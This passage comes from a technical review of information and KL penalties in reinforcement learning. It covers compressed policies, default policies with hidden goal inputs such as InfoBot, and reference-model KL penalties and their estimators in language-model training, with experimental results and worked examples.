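With γ = 0.99, a budget of 2 nats for the episode is 0.02 nats per step. The code in the earlier example, whose mean was off by 0.1 in a single dimension, already uses that much. The missing-observation test on HalfCheetah used one of the tightest budgets in the experiments, 0.1 bits per observation. That is 0.069 nats, so C is about 6.9 and the square root is 1.86. The guarantee therefore gives no information about any of the agents in that test, so their good performance is purely an empirical finding.

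The other result holds when all rewards are positive:

return when blind ≥ [γ/(1 − γ)] exp(x/γ)

where x is the normal agent's discounted total of (1 − γ) ln r minus its information charges. Training an agent to maximise x therefore raises a floor under its performance when blind. If the normal agent earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the floor is 13% of its return at C = 2, where the previous bound is useless, but only about 0.1% at C = 6.9. RPC is also not trained on the logarithm of the reward, so the algorithm in the experiments maximises something slightly different from x.

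### Lower scores and unexplored states

Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of compressed policies is lower reward on the training task, and they doubt that anything can remove it. An independent comparison by You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, gives an idea of how much reward they lose. They tested RPC against plain SAC on six simulated robots, with 20 random seeds for each.

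| Task | RPC | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 26 | 85 |
| Hopper Stand | 568 | 683 |
| Walker Walk | 940 | 962 |
| Cheetah Run | 772 | 811 |
| Humanoid Walk | 53 | 317 |
| Quadruped Walk | 842 | 738 |

These scores are for their own version of RPC, which shares its code with their SAC. The original RPC code scored below SAC on all six tasks. The differences on Walker and Cheetah were small, but RPC hardly learned to make the humanoid walk.

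You et al. then changed the robots' mass and added noise. RPC kept a slightly larger share of its original score than SAC did: 74% against 70% at half the normal mass, 79% against 73% at one and a half times the normal mass, and 92% against 91% with moderate noise in the observations. But SAC had started from higher scores, and under that noise it still scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.57 for RPC on a scale set by the best method's score. A larger information budget might have narrowed the difference in scores, and perhaps in robustness too.

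The penalty also hinders exploration, because it discourages the agent from visiting states it predicts poorly, which are often the ones that would teach it most. An agent that knew how useful an observation would be would accept the penalty whenever the later reward outweighed it. Early in training, the agent doesn't know this, and its latent model is so poor that almost anything new incurs a large penalty. RPC starts with a very small β, which should help. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest going further by maximising information while the agent explores and minimising it only when the policy is updated, but they haven't tested this.

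An agent rewarded only for being predictable may do nothing. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a maze in which the agent is rewarded for moves an observer would expect. Without a small extra penalty for each step, the agent could keep making the expected move forever without changing its position.

### Penalising unpredictable behaviour directly

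Several later methods keep the idea that behaviour should be predictable but apply it to something other than a code. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, apply it to actions. Their agent SPAC has the reward

r(s,a) − β [ln π(a|s) − ln φ(a|recent actions)]

where φ is a network that predicts the next action from the previous ones. This is the earlier penalty on I(S;A) with a better-informed prior. A steady walking rhythm is expensive under a prior that knows only how often each action occurs, and cheap under one that has just seen the last few steps. In a variant called LZ-SAC, an ordinary file-compression program takes the place of the network.

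SPAC earned the most reward per bit on five of eight control tasks, and LZ-SAC did on the other three. SPAC simplified its behaviour by holding some joints still, but on several robots it reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return. When Saanum and colleagues added noise to the observations, LZ-SAC earned the most at every noise level. At the strongest noise, though, its return fell to 28% of normal, about as steep a fall as SAC's. In experiments by You and colleagues, LZ-SAC did much worse. It scored 1 on Humanoid Walk, and under the strongest action noise it kept 68% of its score, while SAC kept 89%.

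TERL, You's own method, rewards actions that a network can predict from the previous action and the codes before and after the action. It beat SAC on all six robots, scoring 479 against 317 on Humanoid Walk, and kept 76% of its score at half mass. But TERL doesn't limit how much the agent uses its observations. If the policy is deterministic, its actions have zero entropy once the codes are known, however complicated the policy is, so any pressure towards simplicity has to come from the limits of the predicting network. The penalty was also very weak. On Walker, making it ten times stronger than the chosen value reduced the size of the compressed trajectories by only 2%, so something else may account for part of the gain.

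Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise unpredictability in the states. Their agent learns a model of its environment and loses reward where the model's predictions are poor. A flickering screen in the background would lower this agent's reward even if its policy ignored the screen, whereas RPC penalises only the information that enters the code.

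They also tested the agents on driving. On a highway, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, as RPC's agents had. With the strongest penalty, average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05, and episodes lasted about 30 steps instead of 24. Total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9, although reward per step fell. At a roundabout, however, the agents kept a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and driving fast got them through it sooner. This is good evidence that a preference for predictable states isn't the same as caution.

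*Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares reinforcement-learning agents with real mice, uses a more selective penalty. It penalises states where the agent's value estimates differ widely between actions, which happens mostly when a predator appears or comes closer. The agent therefore learns to avoid states where the choice of action matters a lot.

### The same divergence in world models

A world model is a network that learns to simulate the environment so that the agent can practise inside the simulation. Training one usually involves the same kind of KL divergence as RPC, between a code that includes the latest observation and a prediction made without it. This divergence normally appears only in the model's training loss, so it shapes the codes but does not reward the agent for seeking out predictable states.

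In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) use the divergence as an information bottleneck. Their model has to predict rewards but doesn't have to reconstruct images, so it can leave out anything that is both unpredictable and irrelevant to reward, such as a television in the background. They tested this with a real robot that had to cross a room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of training, the robot reached its goal in 62.5% of attempts, while one trained with Dreamer, a well-known algorithm whose model reconstructs the images, never reached it.

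The televisions were on during training, so this tests only learning amid familiar distractions. The bottleneck taught the encoder to discard those, but this didn't carry over to new ones. Zhu and colleagues tested new distractions separately, by training simulated robots against plain backgrounds and then switching to videos. The encoder could give erratic codes for the unfamiliar images, even though the physics hadn't changed. It needed further training on the new images, including ten pairs of matching runs with the old and new backgrounds, and then recovered nearly all of its performance within 50,000 steps.

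More recent work combines the bottleneck with other sources of robustness. *GIRL* (2026) adds an information constraint to a Dreamer-style model so that it can simulate longer stretches reliably, but attributes its resistance to visual distractions to a separate, pretrained vision network that already distinguishes objects from backgrounds. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the uncertainty that remains in a trained model's predictions as a measure of disturbances the agent can't observe, such as an unexpected push. A model can learn about these disturbances only from states where they occur, and a penalty like RPC's would teach the agent to avoid those states.

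## Default policies that see less than the agent

Penalizing an agent for using any of its observations can be too broad. An agent that has to reach different places in a maze needs to see the walls whatever its destination, so penalizing it for looking at them does little good. Behavior that suits only one destination is less likely to be useful for others. A selective penalty therefore applies only to the agent's use of a chosen input, such as the goal, g, and not to its use of the state.

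To do this, the training algorithm compares the agent's policy, π(a|s,g), with a default policy, π₀(a|s), which doesn't receive the goal. It maximises the average return minus β times

KL(π(a|s,g)‖π₀(a|s))

added up over the steps of an episode. The agent never has to follow the default policy, which serves only as the prior.

### A corridor and a junction

Suppose an agent takes ten steps down a corridor to a junction, and its goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In the corridor, the agent goes forward wherever the goal is. The default policy can also go forward every time, so the penalty is log₂(1/1), or zero. At the junction, the agent turns the right way with certainty, while the default policy turns each way half the time because it doesn't receive the goal as input. The penalty there is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit.

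The 11 steps use one bit in total. With the best prior that sees neither the goal nor the state, they would use 5.8 bits, mostly because the total would also include the information the agent uses to notice that the corridor has ended.

Reaching less common goals uses more information. If three quarters of the goals are on the left, turning left uses 0.42 bits and turning right uses 2. If the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the best policy turns left for every goal once β exceeds about 0.91 per nat.

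The quantity behind the penalty is the conditional mutual information between action and goal, which measures how much the goal reveals about the action once the state is known:

I(A;G|S) = average over s and g of KL(π(a|s,g)‖p(a|s))

Here p(a|s) is the agent's behaviour in state s, averaged over the goals it has when it is there. As with state-independent priors, the penalty is an upper bound on this information, whatever the default policy:

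average KL(π(a|s,g)‖π₀(a|s)) = I(A;G|S) + average over s of KL(p(a|s)‖π₀(a|s))

I(A;G|S) weights each goal by its probability given the current state, but *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) defines the default policy by averaging over all goals, however unlikely they are in that state. Past the junction, only agents with a left-hand goal are in the left arm, so knowing the goal gives no further information about their actions and I(A;G|S) is zero. InfoBot's default policy, however, turns round half the time there, because it includes what an agent with a right-hand goal would do in the left arm. Each further step along the arm therefore adds one bit to the penalty. The experiments avoid this problem because they use a fixed prior.

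### How InfoBot limits goal information

InfoBot has a goal encoder, which reads the state and the goal and outputs a noisy code, z. A second network chooses the action from the state and z. Since the goal can affect the action only through z,

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S) ≤ average KL(p(z|s,g)‖r(z))

where r(z) is a standard normal distribution. This is the VIB again, except that the policy also gets the raw state. In Igl's setting that would have defeated the purpose, but here only the goal has to pass through the bottleneck. The encoder would also pay for putting details of the state into z, and has no reason to, because the second network has them already.

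The objective is the average return minus β times this last divergence. Goyal and colleagues also include the penalty in the reward, because they want the agent to avoid places where it will need a lot of goal information. Their formula for the modified reward adds the divergence instead of subtracting it, an inconsistency that also appears in the later paper by Lu and colleagues.

This penalty discourages an agent from memorising what to do for each goal. Since the agent isn't penalised for using information about the state, it can still memorise training mazes without being directly discouraged.

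### Larger mazes without further training

Goyal and colleagues trained agents on small grid worlds and tested the frozen policies on larger ones. In MultiRoom, the agent sees only a 3×3 patch and must reach the last room in a chain. After training on two rooms, their agent, InfoBot, solved nearly all the mazes with ten small rooms. An ordinary actor-critic agent (A2C) that also received the goal solved fewer than half.

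In FindObj, nine rooms form a square and the agent has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. All agents trained on rooms of 3×3 squares.

| Agent | Success in 5×5 rooms | Success in 8×8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A2C with the goal as input | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot with β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The comparison with the β = 0 agent is the most informative because that agent has the same network without the penalty. The network alone made the results worse, and the penalty added 37 percentage points in both sizes of room. Both sizes were larger than any room used in training, so the gain is zero-shot.

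The agents' habits suggest why they could handle larger mazes. In MultiRoom they followed the walls, which leads to the end of a chain of rooms of any length. In FindObj they went straight from doorway to doorway, looking into each room. Neither habit needs much information about the goal. The goal input was the agent's distance from its destination, which in a larger maze takes values that never occurred in training. An agent that mostly ignores this input is less likely to be misled by them.

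Two other tests gave similar results. In a maze based on Pac-Man, agents trained on a 6×6 grid were tested on an 11×11 one. InfoBot reached the goal 64% of the time, compared with 8% for PPO and 47% for the best alternative, which used a curiosity bonus. In a grid world with written instructions such as "Go to the northernmost tree", InfoBot scored 0.81 on new maps and instructions, compared with 0.59 for a network without a bottleneck. Neither test included a version of InfoBot with β = 0, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the rest of the design.

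The chosen input can be something other than a goal, such as messages from other agents. When Goyal and colleagues penalized cooperating agents for using each other's messages, average reward rose in both training and testing. In testing, it rose from −0.47 to −0.38. The drop from training to testing shrank slightly, from 0.11 to 0.09.

The reported grid-world results use whichever of five β values gave the largest improvement in each environment. This probably exaggerates the gains, but it is unlikely to account for all 37 points.

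The encoder also has to read a new goal before it can compress it. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* that it may fail to compress an unfamiliar goal, since it learned to compress only the training goals. In their version, a network takes only the state as input and outputs the probability of consulting the goal. If the agent doesn't consult the goal, z is random noise and an unfamiliar goal can't affect the action. In mazes, the agent learned to consult the goal mainly near doorways.

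### Using decision states to explore

Goyal and colleagues use the term "decision states" for states where the agent uses a lot of goal information. In the example, only the junction is a decision state. Every square in the corridor lies on the way to both goals, so a method that selects squares on many successful routes would select the whole corridor.

They use these states to help a new agent explore. They freeze the trained encoder, discard the network that chose the actions, and train a new policy on the reward

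r(s,a) + (β/√c(s)) KL(p(z|s,g)‖r(z))

where c(s) counts visits to the state. The divergence that was a penalty in the first stage is now a bonus, which attracts the agent to places that look like junctions. After 100 visits to a state, the bonus is a tenth of its original size.

The new policy learns in the test environment, so its success isn't zero-shot. The obvious baseline is a bonus of β/√c(s), which rewards rarely visited states without using the encoder. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with its own implementation because InfoBot's code wasn't public.

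| Success rate after training | InfoBot bonus | Visit-count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms, Goyal and colleagues | 90% | 95% |
| Five rooms, Goyal and colleagues | 85% | 0% |
| Three rooms, Modhe and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Five rooms, Modhe and colleagues | 79.1% | 99.7% |
| Six larger rooms, Modhe and colleagues | 90.9% | 86.8% |

The case for the bonus depended on the five-room maze result, which the replication reversed. The original visit-count agent may have been badly tuned. In the six-room maze, InfoBot led by four points, but the standard errors were 1.2 and 2.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

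IR-VIC finds decision states without any goals. The agent receives a random instruction, called an option, and earns reward if its option can be inferred from its final position. A penalty on option information then picks out the states where the option matters. A bonus for visiting similar states led to 99.4% success in five rooms and 92.9% in six. An agent's past observations can reveal which option it is following, so a policy with a memory could get this information without incurring the penalty. Modhe and colleagues therefore gave a memory to the encoder but not to the network that chooses actions.

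### Training the default policy alongside the agent

InfoBot's grid worlds provide most of the zero-shot evidence for selective penalties. Related methods mainly aim at faster learning, and their experiments measure that.

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), an early example, trained a separate policy for each of several tasks, with a KL penalty towards a shared policy that did not receive the task's identity as input. The shared policy learned to imitate the average of the task policies, so behaviour learned on one task could spread to the others. In 3D environments, the agents learned faster and more reliably than ordinary multitask agents.

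Galashov and colleagues generalised this to any hidden input, with one network for the agent and another for the default policy. Each update adjusts the agent's policy to increase return minus β times the divergence, and moves the default policy towards the agent's recent actions. The default policy can't distinguish situations that differ only in the hidden input, so at best it reproduces the agent's average behaviour across them. If it does this perfectly, the penalty equals the conditional mutual information.

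They tested the method on simulated robots, with an entropy bonus as the baseline and five random seeds per experiment. When rewards were rare and the body was complicated, such as a four-legged robot or a humanoid, a default policy that saw only the body made learning considerably faster. They show the speed-ups as learning curves but don't quantify them. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to go to one of several targets. As the number of targets rose from one to three, the baseline got much worse, while the robot with the default policy still solved the task reliably.

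The default policy had learned to walk, which helps the robot find a target by chance. The divergence was low while the robot walked between targets and rose sharply near each one, where it had to stop and turn.

The penalty helped little or not at all when the agent had a simple body or frequent rewards. A humanoid with frequent rewards learned faster at first and then more slowly, perhaps because the penalty kept it standing still, as it had early in training. Reducing the penalty over time helped.

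Galashov and colleagues also reused trained default policies on new tasks, though the agent itself again had to learn each new task. A robot that had to push a box to a target and then walk to another target learned faster with a default policy trained on simple walking. It learned faster still with one trained on an earlier box-pushing task, especially if that default policy could see the box.

### Why the default policy must not see everything

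If the default policy in the corridor example could see the goal, it would turn left exactly when the agent does. The divergence at the junction would be zero, as it is everywhere else. The same holds for any policy the agent could learn, however complicated, so the penalty would no longer favour one policy over another. Teh and colleagues note that this happens in Distral when there is only one task, so without an extra entropy bonus the agent just maximises its return.

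During training, a default policy with full information lags behind the agent and slows its changes, like a trust region. Galashov and colleagues found that even penalising divergence from an old copy of the agent gave faster learning than the baseline, but hiding the goal from the default policy worked better. Fixed priors with full information, such as the reference models used in language-model training, act differently because they can't follow the agent.

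What the default policy can learn depends on what it still sees.

| Hidden from the default policy | What it can learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | How to move the body | Largest gains in most robot tasks with rare rewards |
| The target, but not the box | How to approach and push the box | Better still in some box-pushing tasks |
| Earlier images | How to react to the current view | Better than a uniform prior in 3D mazes |
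| All images, but not past actions | To keep moving in the same direction | Also better, but slightly less so |
| Everything | How often each action is useful | Surprisingly good in 3D mazes |

The last three rows come from an experiment by Galashov and colleagues on 30 tasks with 648 possible actions. The default policy that saw nothing, a learned state-independent prior, put about 70% of its probability on moving forward and 10% on moving backward. When the researchers went back to a small set of actions chosen by hand, the gains disappeared. The main benefit was therefore learning which actions are worth trying, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of hiding the goal. In the robot tasks, the default policy always saw the body, so those experiments don't show the effect of hiding it.

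Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, compared default policies with different inputs on a task where a four-legged robot earns 10 points for moving a box to a target, 10 for walking to another target and 50 more for doing both. Most agents learned only to walk to their target. The agent that learned fastest had a default policy that saw the body and the box, which led the agent to keep pushing the box around until it found the larger reward. On three other tasks, partial information again beat full information, though any default policy was better than none.

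The penalty also depends on the kind of distribution the default policy can represent. Suppose steering is a number, with −1 for left and +1 for right, and the agent's steering is centred on one of these values with a standard deviation of 0.1. A default policy that can represent both options is still one bit away from the agent at the junction. A default policy that outputs a single normal distribution has to cover both options, so it centres on 0, which would steer the agent into the wall. The divergence is then 3.3 bits, and the extra 2.3 bits penalise the agent for a limitation of the default policy. Tirumala and colleagues suggest more flexible distributions for such cases.

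### Too little history and too much

A default policy meant for new tasks faces a further difficulty, because its own inputs may look unfamiliar there. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, state the trade-off as two theorems. If c is a subset of the inputs b, and p and q are their distributions in the old and new tasks, then

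KL(p(b)‖q(b)) ≥ KL(p(c)‖q(c))

Extra inputs can therefore only increase the KL divergence between the tasks. For example, an agent that has only visited two corridors in a row has never seen the history of a third visit, but it has often left a corridor. The other theorem is that extra inputs, on average, let the default policy imitate the agent more closely.

A larger difference in inputs doesn't guarantee worse performance, since a network may ignore the inputs that changed. The experiments show that the problem can be serious. Salter and colleagues trained on pairs of corridors and on stacks of two blocks. They then froze the basic skills and the default policy, which favours some skills over others, and trained a new policy for 150,000 steps to choose among the skills. They averaged the scores over seven random seeds.

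| What the default policy sees | Two corridors, one final reward (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned default policy | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One step of history | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Twenty steps with a learned filter | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

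The current observation is probably not enough for the default policy because it doesn't show whether the agent is entering or leaving a corridor. Adding the previous step provides that information, but most earlier history does harm. SAC with memory, trained from scratch on each task, scored almost nothing after a million steps.

The filter in the last row gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, and training favours putting most of the weight on a few inputs. It gave most weight to the agent's most recent actions. In the corridors it also kept some of the current observation, which the agent needs to tell when it has reached the end. With a learned filter, the researcher doesn't have to choose what to hide. But the filter learns only from the old tasks, so it will remove an input that was useless in all of them, even if a new task depends on it.

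## KL penalties towards a reference model in language-model training

The most widely used KL penalty on policies comes from the training of language models. The policy is the model itself. It reads a prompt, x, and writes a response, y, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reward, r(x,y), scores the finished response, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm maximises the average over prompts of

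E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(y|x)‖π_ref(y|x))

The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Developers add the penalty to keep the model's language fluent, preserve its earlier abilities and stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. The reference model receives the same inputs as the policy, unlike a state-independent prior or a default policy with restricted inputs.

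### The best policy under the penalty

For any one prompt, this is the same problem as a single decision with a fixed prior, and the solution has the same form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also gives the loss from using any other policy. Its objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

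Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e², or 7.39, so accuracy becomes

0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 0.649

The KL divergence from the reference is 0.649 ln(0.649/0.2) + 0.351 ln(0.351/0.8), or 0.47 nats. The penalty on this divergence lowers the objective by 0.24, from 0.65 to 0.41. A policy that always answered correctly would have a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and an objective of 0.195, slightly below the untrained reference's 0.2.

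With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, the best policy therefore answers it correctly only 0.7% of the time at β = 0.5, but 96% of the time at β = 0.1. The formula also multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so if the reference gets most of its correct answers from a lucky shortcut, the best policy will too.

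### Why this isn't an information bottleneck

The reference penalty can rank policies in the opposite order from an information bottleneck, because it penalizes departing from the reference, while the bottleneck penalizes using the prompt. Suppose two questions are equally common, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no", and the reference gets each right 90% of the time. A policy that always says "yes" ignores the prompt, so it has no bottleneck penalty, but it does have a reference penalty because it departs from the reference. The ranking reverses for a policy that copies the reference, which has no reference penalty but is penalized by the bottleneck because its answers depend on the prompt.

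| Policy | I(prompt; answer) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.53 bits | 0 nats |
| Always right | 1 bit | 0.11 nats |
| Always "yes" | 0 bits | 1.20 nats |

The policy that ignores the prompt is the simplest of the three and receives by far the largest penalty. The penalty also puts no upper bound on I(prompt; answer), since a policy that copies the reference receives no penalty, however much the reference's answers depend on the prompt.

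The penalty does limit complexity in a narrower sense. Let W stand for whatever the model picked up during reinforcement learning, such as which answers earned reward. The reference sees the prompt but knows nothing of W. By the same argument as for default policies,

average KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ I(Y;W|X)

where X is the prompt, Y is the response, and the average runs over possible training runs as well as prompts. Once the prompt is known, a response can reveal at most this much about what training taught the model. So the penalty is a bottleneck on the lessons of reinforcement learning, and leaves alone everything the model learned before.

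Even this limit applies only to the prompts on which the training algorithm computes the penalty. A model trained only on maths problems incurs no penalty for changing its answers about biology. How far those answers drift from the reference model's depends on how the network generalises from maths to biology.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. Algorithms estimate it from the responses the model happens to write. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two most common estimators. With ρ = π_ref/π for each token, they are

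K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

K1 and K3 both equal the true divergence when summed over tokens and averaged over the policy's own responses. For instance, if the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75, K1 is 0.69 for the first and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14 nats. Many programmers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less.

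Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given response and how likely the policy is to produce that response. Putting the estimator in the reward accounts only for the change in likelihood, while putting it in the training loss and differentiating it directly accounts only for the change in the estimate.

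For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so K1 gives the right gradient when added to the reward but adds only noise when added to the loss. K3 gives the wrong gradient in either place on its own. Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss corrects the gradient, as long as the model trains only on responses it has just generated.

A single choice between two tokens shows how wrong the gradient can be. Suppose the policy picks the first token 99% of the time and the reference picks each token half the time. The middle column below gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the first token. A positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference.

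| Where the estimator goes | Average gradient in the example | Shah and colleagues' training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.045 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.44 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | Stable |

Using K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The reference picks the second token 50 times as often as the policy does, so the policy should pick it more often. The K1 penalty for picking it would be −3.9, which raises the reward, but the K3 penalty is 45, so training makes the token even rarer.

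Putting K3 in the loss at least gives a gradient with the right sign. This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), computed token by token on the policy's own text. In effect, the model learns to imitate the reference while it learns to increase reward. GRPO, a popular variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a critic, uses this version, so the gradient a program follows can differ from that of its stated objective.

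### Training on mathematics, testing on science

Shah and colleagues then measured how much these choices matter for real models. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. They used values of β from 0.05 to 1 and sampled each batch from the current policy.

Using K1 in the loss made training unstable at two of four values of β for Qwen and at three of four for Llama. When training was stable, Qwen did about as well as it did with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Using K3 in the reward led to some form of collapse at every value of β.

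To compare the two stable versions, they trained for 250 steps and tested on two sets of maths problems and on the college physics, chemistry and biology questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each score averages 32 attempts per question and three training seeds. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by these margins:

| Model | Maths tests | MMLU science tests |
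|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative improvements, so a rise from 40% to 47.6% would count as 19%. The two models differ in where the correct gradient helps most, so it is hard to credit the improvement to anything specific to generalisation. The science tests are also small, with 118, 113 and 165 questions. Repeated attempts don't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions, although comparing both versions on the same questions reduces it.

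The experiment gives good reason to implement the penalty correctly, but much less reason to use one at all, because the science comparison only compares one penalty with another. The training curves include an unpenalised run (β = 0), but they track maths performance, and the reported science gains are not measured against that run. The limited evidence on penalty strength points against a benefit, since raising β lowered scores on both the maths and science tests. If staying close to the reference protected a model's performance outside its training subject, a stronger penalty might be expected to help most on science. A penalty with β below 0.05 might still help.

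The penalty was more useful when the training responses came from older versions of the model, as happens in large runs where many machines generate responses while another updates the model. Shah and colleagues let the responses lag by up to ten updates and used β = 0.005. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, and K1 in the reward again performed better in tests. They note that regularly replacing the reference with a newer model can close the performance gap between penalised and unpenalised training. Used this way, the penalty stabilises training and has little bearing on how much of the prompt the model uses.

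### Training without the penalty

Many developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) list several projects that improved their results this way, and their own experiments also support omitting it. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on maths for 500 steps without the penalty (β = 0). The final versions scored 51.5% and 66.9% on a 500-problem test, against 51.5% and 66.8% for versions saved earlier, which gives no sign of late deterioration. In runs with a penalty towards a reference adjusted to favour its most likely responses, smaller values of β gave better and more stable scores. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't measure changes in the models' other abilities.

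A theorem in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests why removing the penalty can do so little harm. When rewards are 0 or 1, and under some regularity conditions, a policy-gradient algorithm with no penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref) among those the model can represent. If the model can represent any policy, this is the reference with its wrong answers removed, which is also the limit of the formula for π* as β goes to zero. In the 20% example, this policy is 1.61 nats from the reference. Sampling its own responses during training keeps the model near its starting point, because training can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes.

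Real training satisfies these conditions only roughly, and unpenalised runs do fail. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue and on programming problems. Without a constraint, reward rose, then dropped suddenly as divergence from the reference rose sharply. An ordinary KL penalty kept training stable, but reward levelled off early. A learned reward model scored the dialogue, and policies can exploit errors in such a model. But compilers and unit tests scored the programs, so checkable rewards alone don't make the penalty unnecessary.

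### References that move

Letting the reference change is a compromise between a fixed reference, which can hold the model back, and no reference, which can let it collapse. In Ma's method, the frozen original model receives the question and the trained model's response, then makes the smallest corrections it can, repeating the response word for word if nothing is wrong. If the edited version earns more reward than the original response, the trained model learns to produce it. The constraint is therefore strong when the trained model writes nonsense and almost absent when it writes well, even if it has moved far from the original model.

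Rewards kept rising under this constraint on both tasks. Ma and colleagues also added it to DAPO, a descendant of GRPO, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. Averaged over four sets of Python problems outside the training data, the result was 30.8% better in relative terms than with DAPO alone. These test problems are still short programming tasks. The corrected responses also give the model new examples to learn from, so some of the improvement could come from those examples instead of a better constraint.

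Zhang proposes a simpler moving reference, the version of the model that wrote the training data. He aims to learn from old responses without the importance weights that PPO clips. Because this reference follows the policy, the penalty works like a trust region. If two successive rounds at β = 0.5 both reached their optimum, accuracy would be 65% after the first and 93% after the second, the same 93% that one round at β = 0.25 would reach with a fixed reference. With enough rounds, the policy approaches the one that training without a penalty would produce.

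### Remembering old tasks and handling new ones

Supporters of reference penalties often cite their effect on forgetting. But keeping old abilities is different from applying a newly learned skill to unfamiliar tasks. A model that never changes would keep all its old abilities without learning any new skill. Researchers have used the same test to measure both. Shah and colleagues used parts of MMLU to measure performance outside the training domain, while Shenfeld and colleagues used MMLU to measure what a model had retained.

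Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of its earlier ability, even without an explicit KL penalty.

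KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the forgetting. A small image experiment tested this with less compute. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on digits alone. In this second stage, any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different policies could be perfect at the new task. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far its weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

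In the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its original behaviour, then used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the divergence deliberately and saw the predicted effect on forgetting.

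The relationship between divergence and forgetting looks looser in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also found less forgetting and smaller divergences with reinforcement learning than with supervised training. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Measurement error may partly explain the weaker correlation, since the paper estimates each divergence from only 100 examples.

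There is a fair case that staying close to the reference helps a model retain what it has already learned. It is less clear whether an explicit penalty adds much, because reinforcement learning already keeps the model fairly close to the reference without one. None of these experiments shows that a smaller divergence makes a new skill transfer better. Testing this would require tasks that the original model did badly on and that the training didn't cover.

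### Bottlenecks that become entropy bonuses

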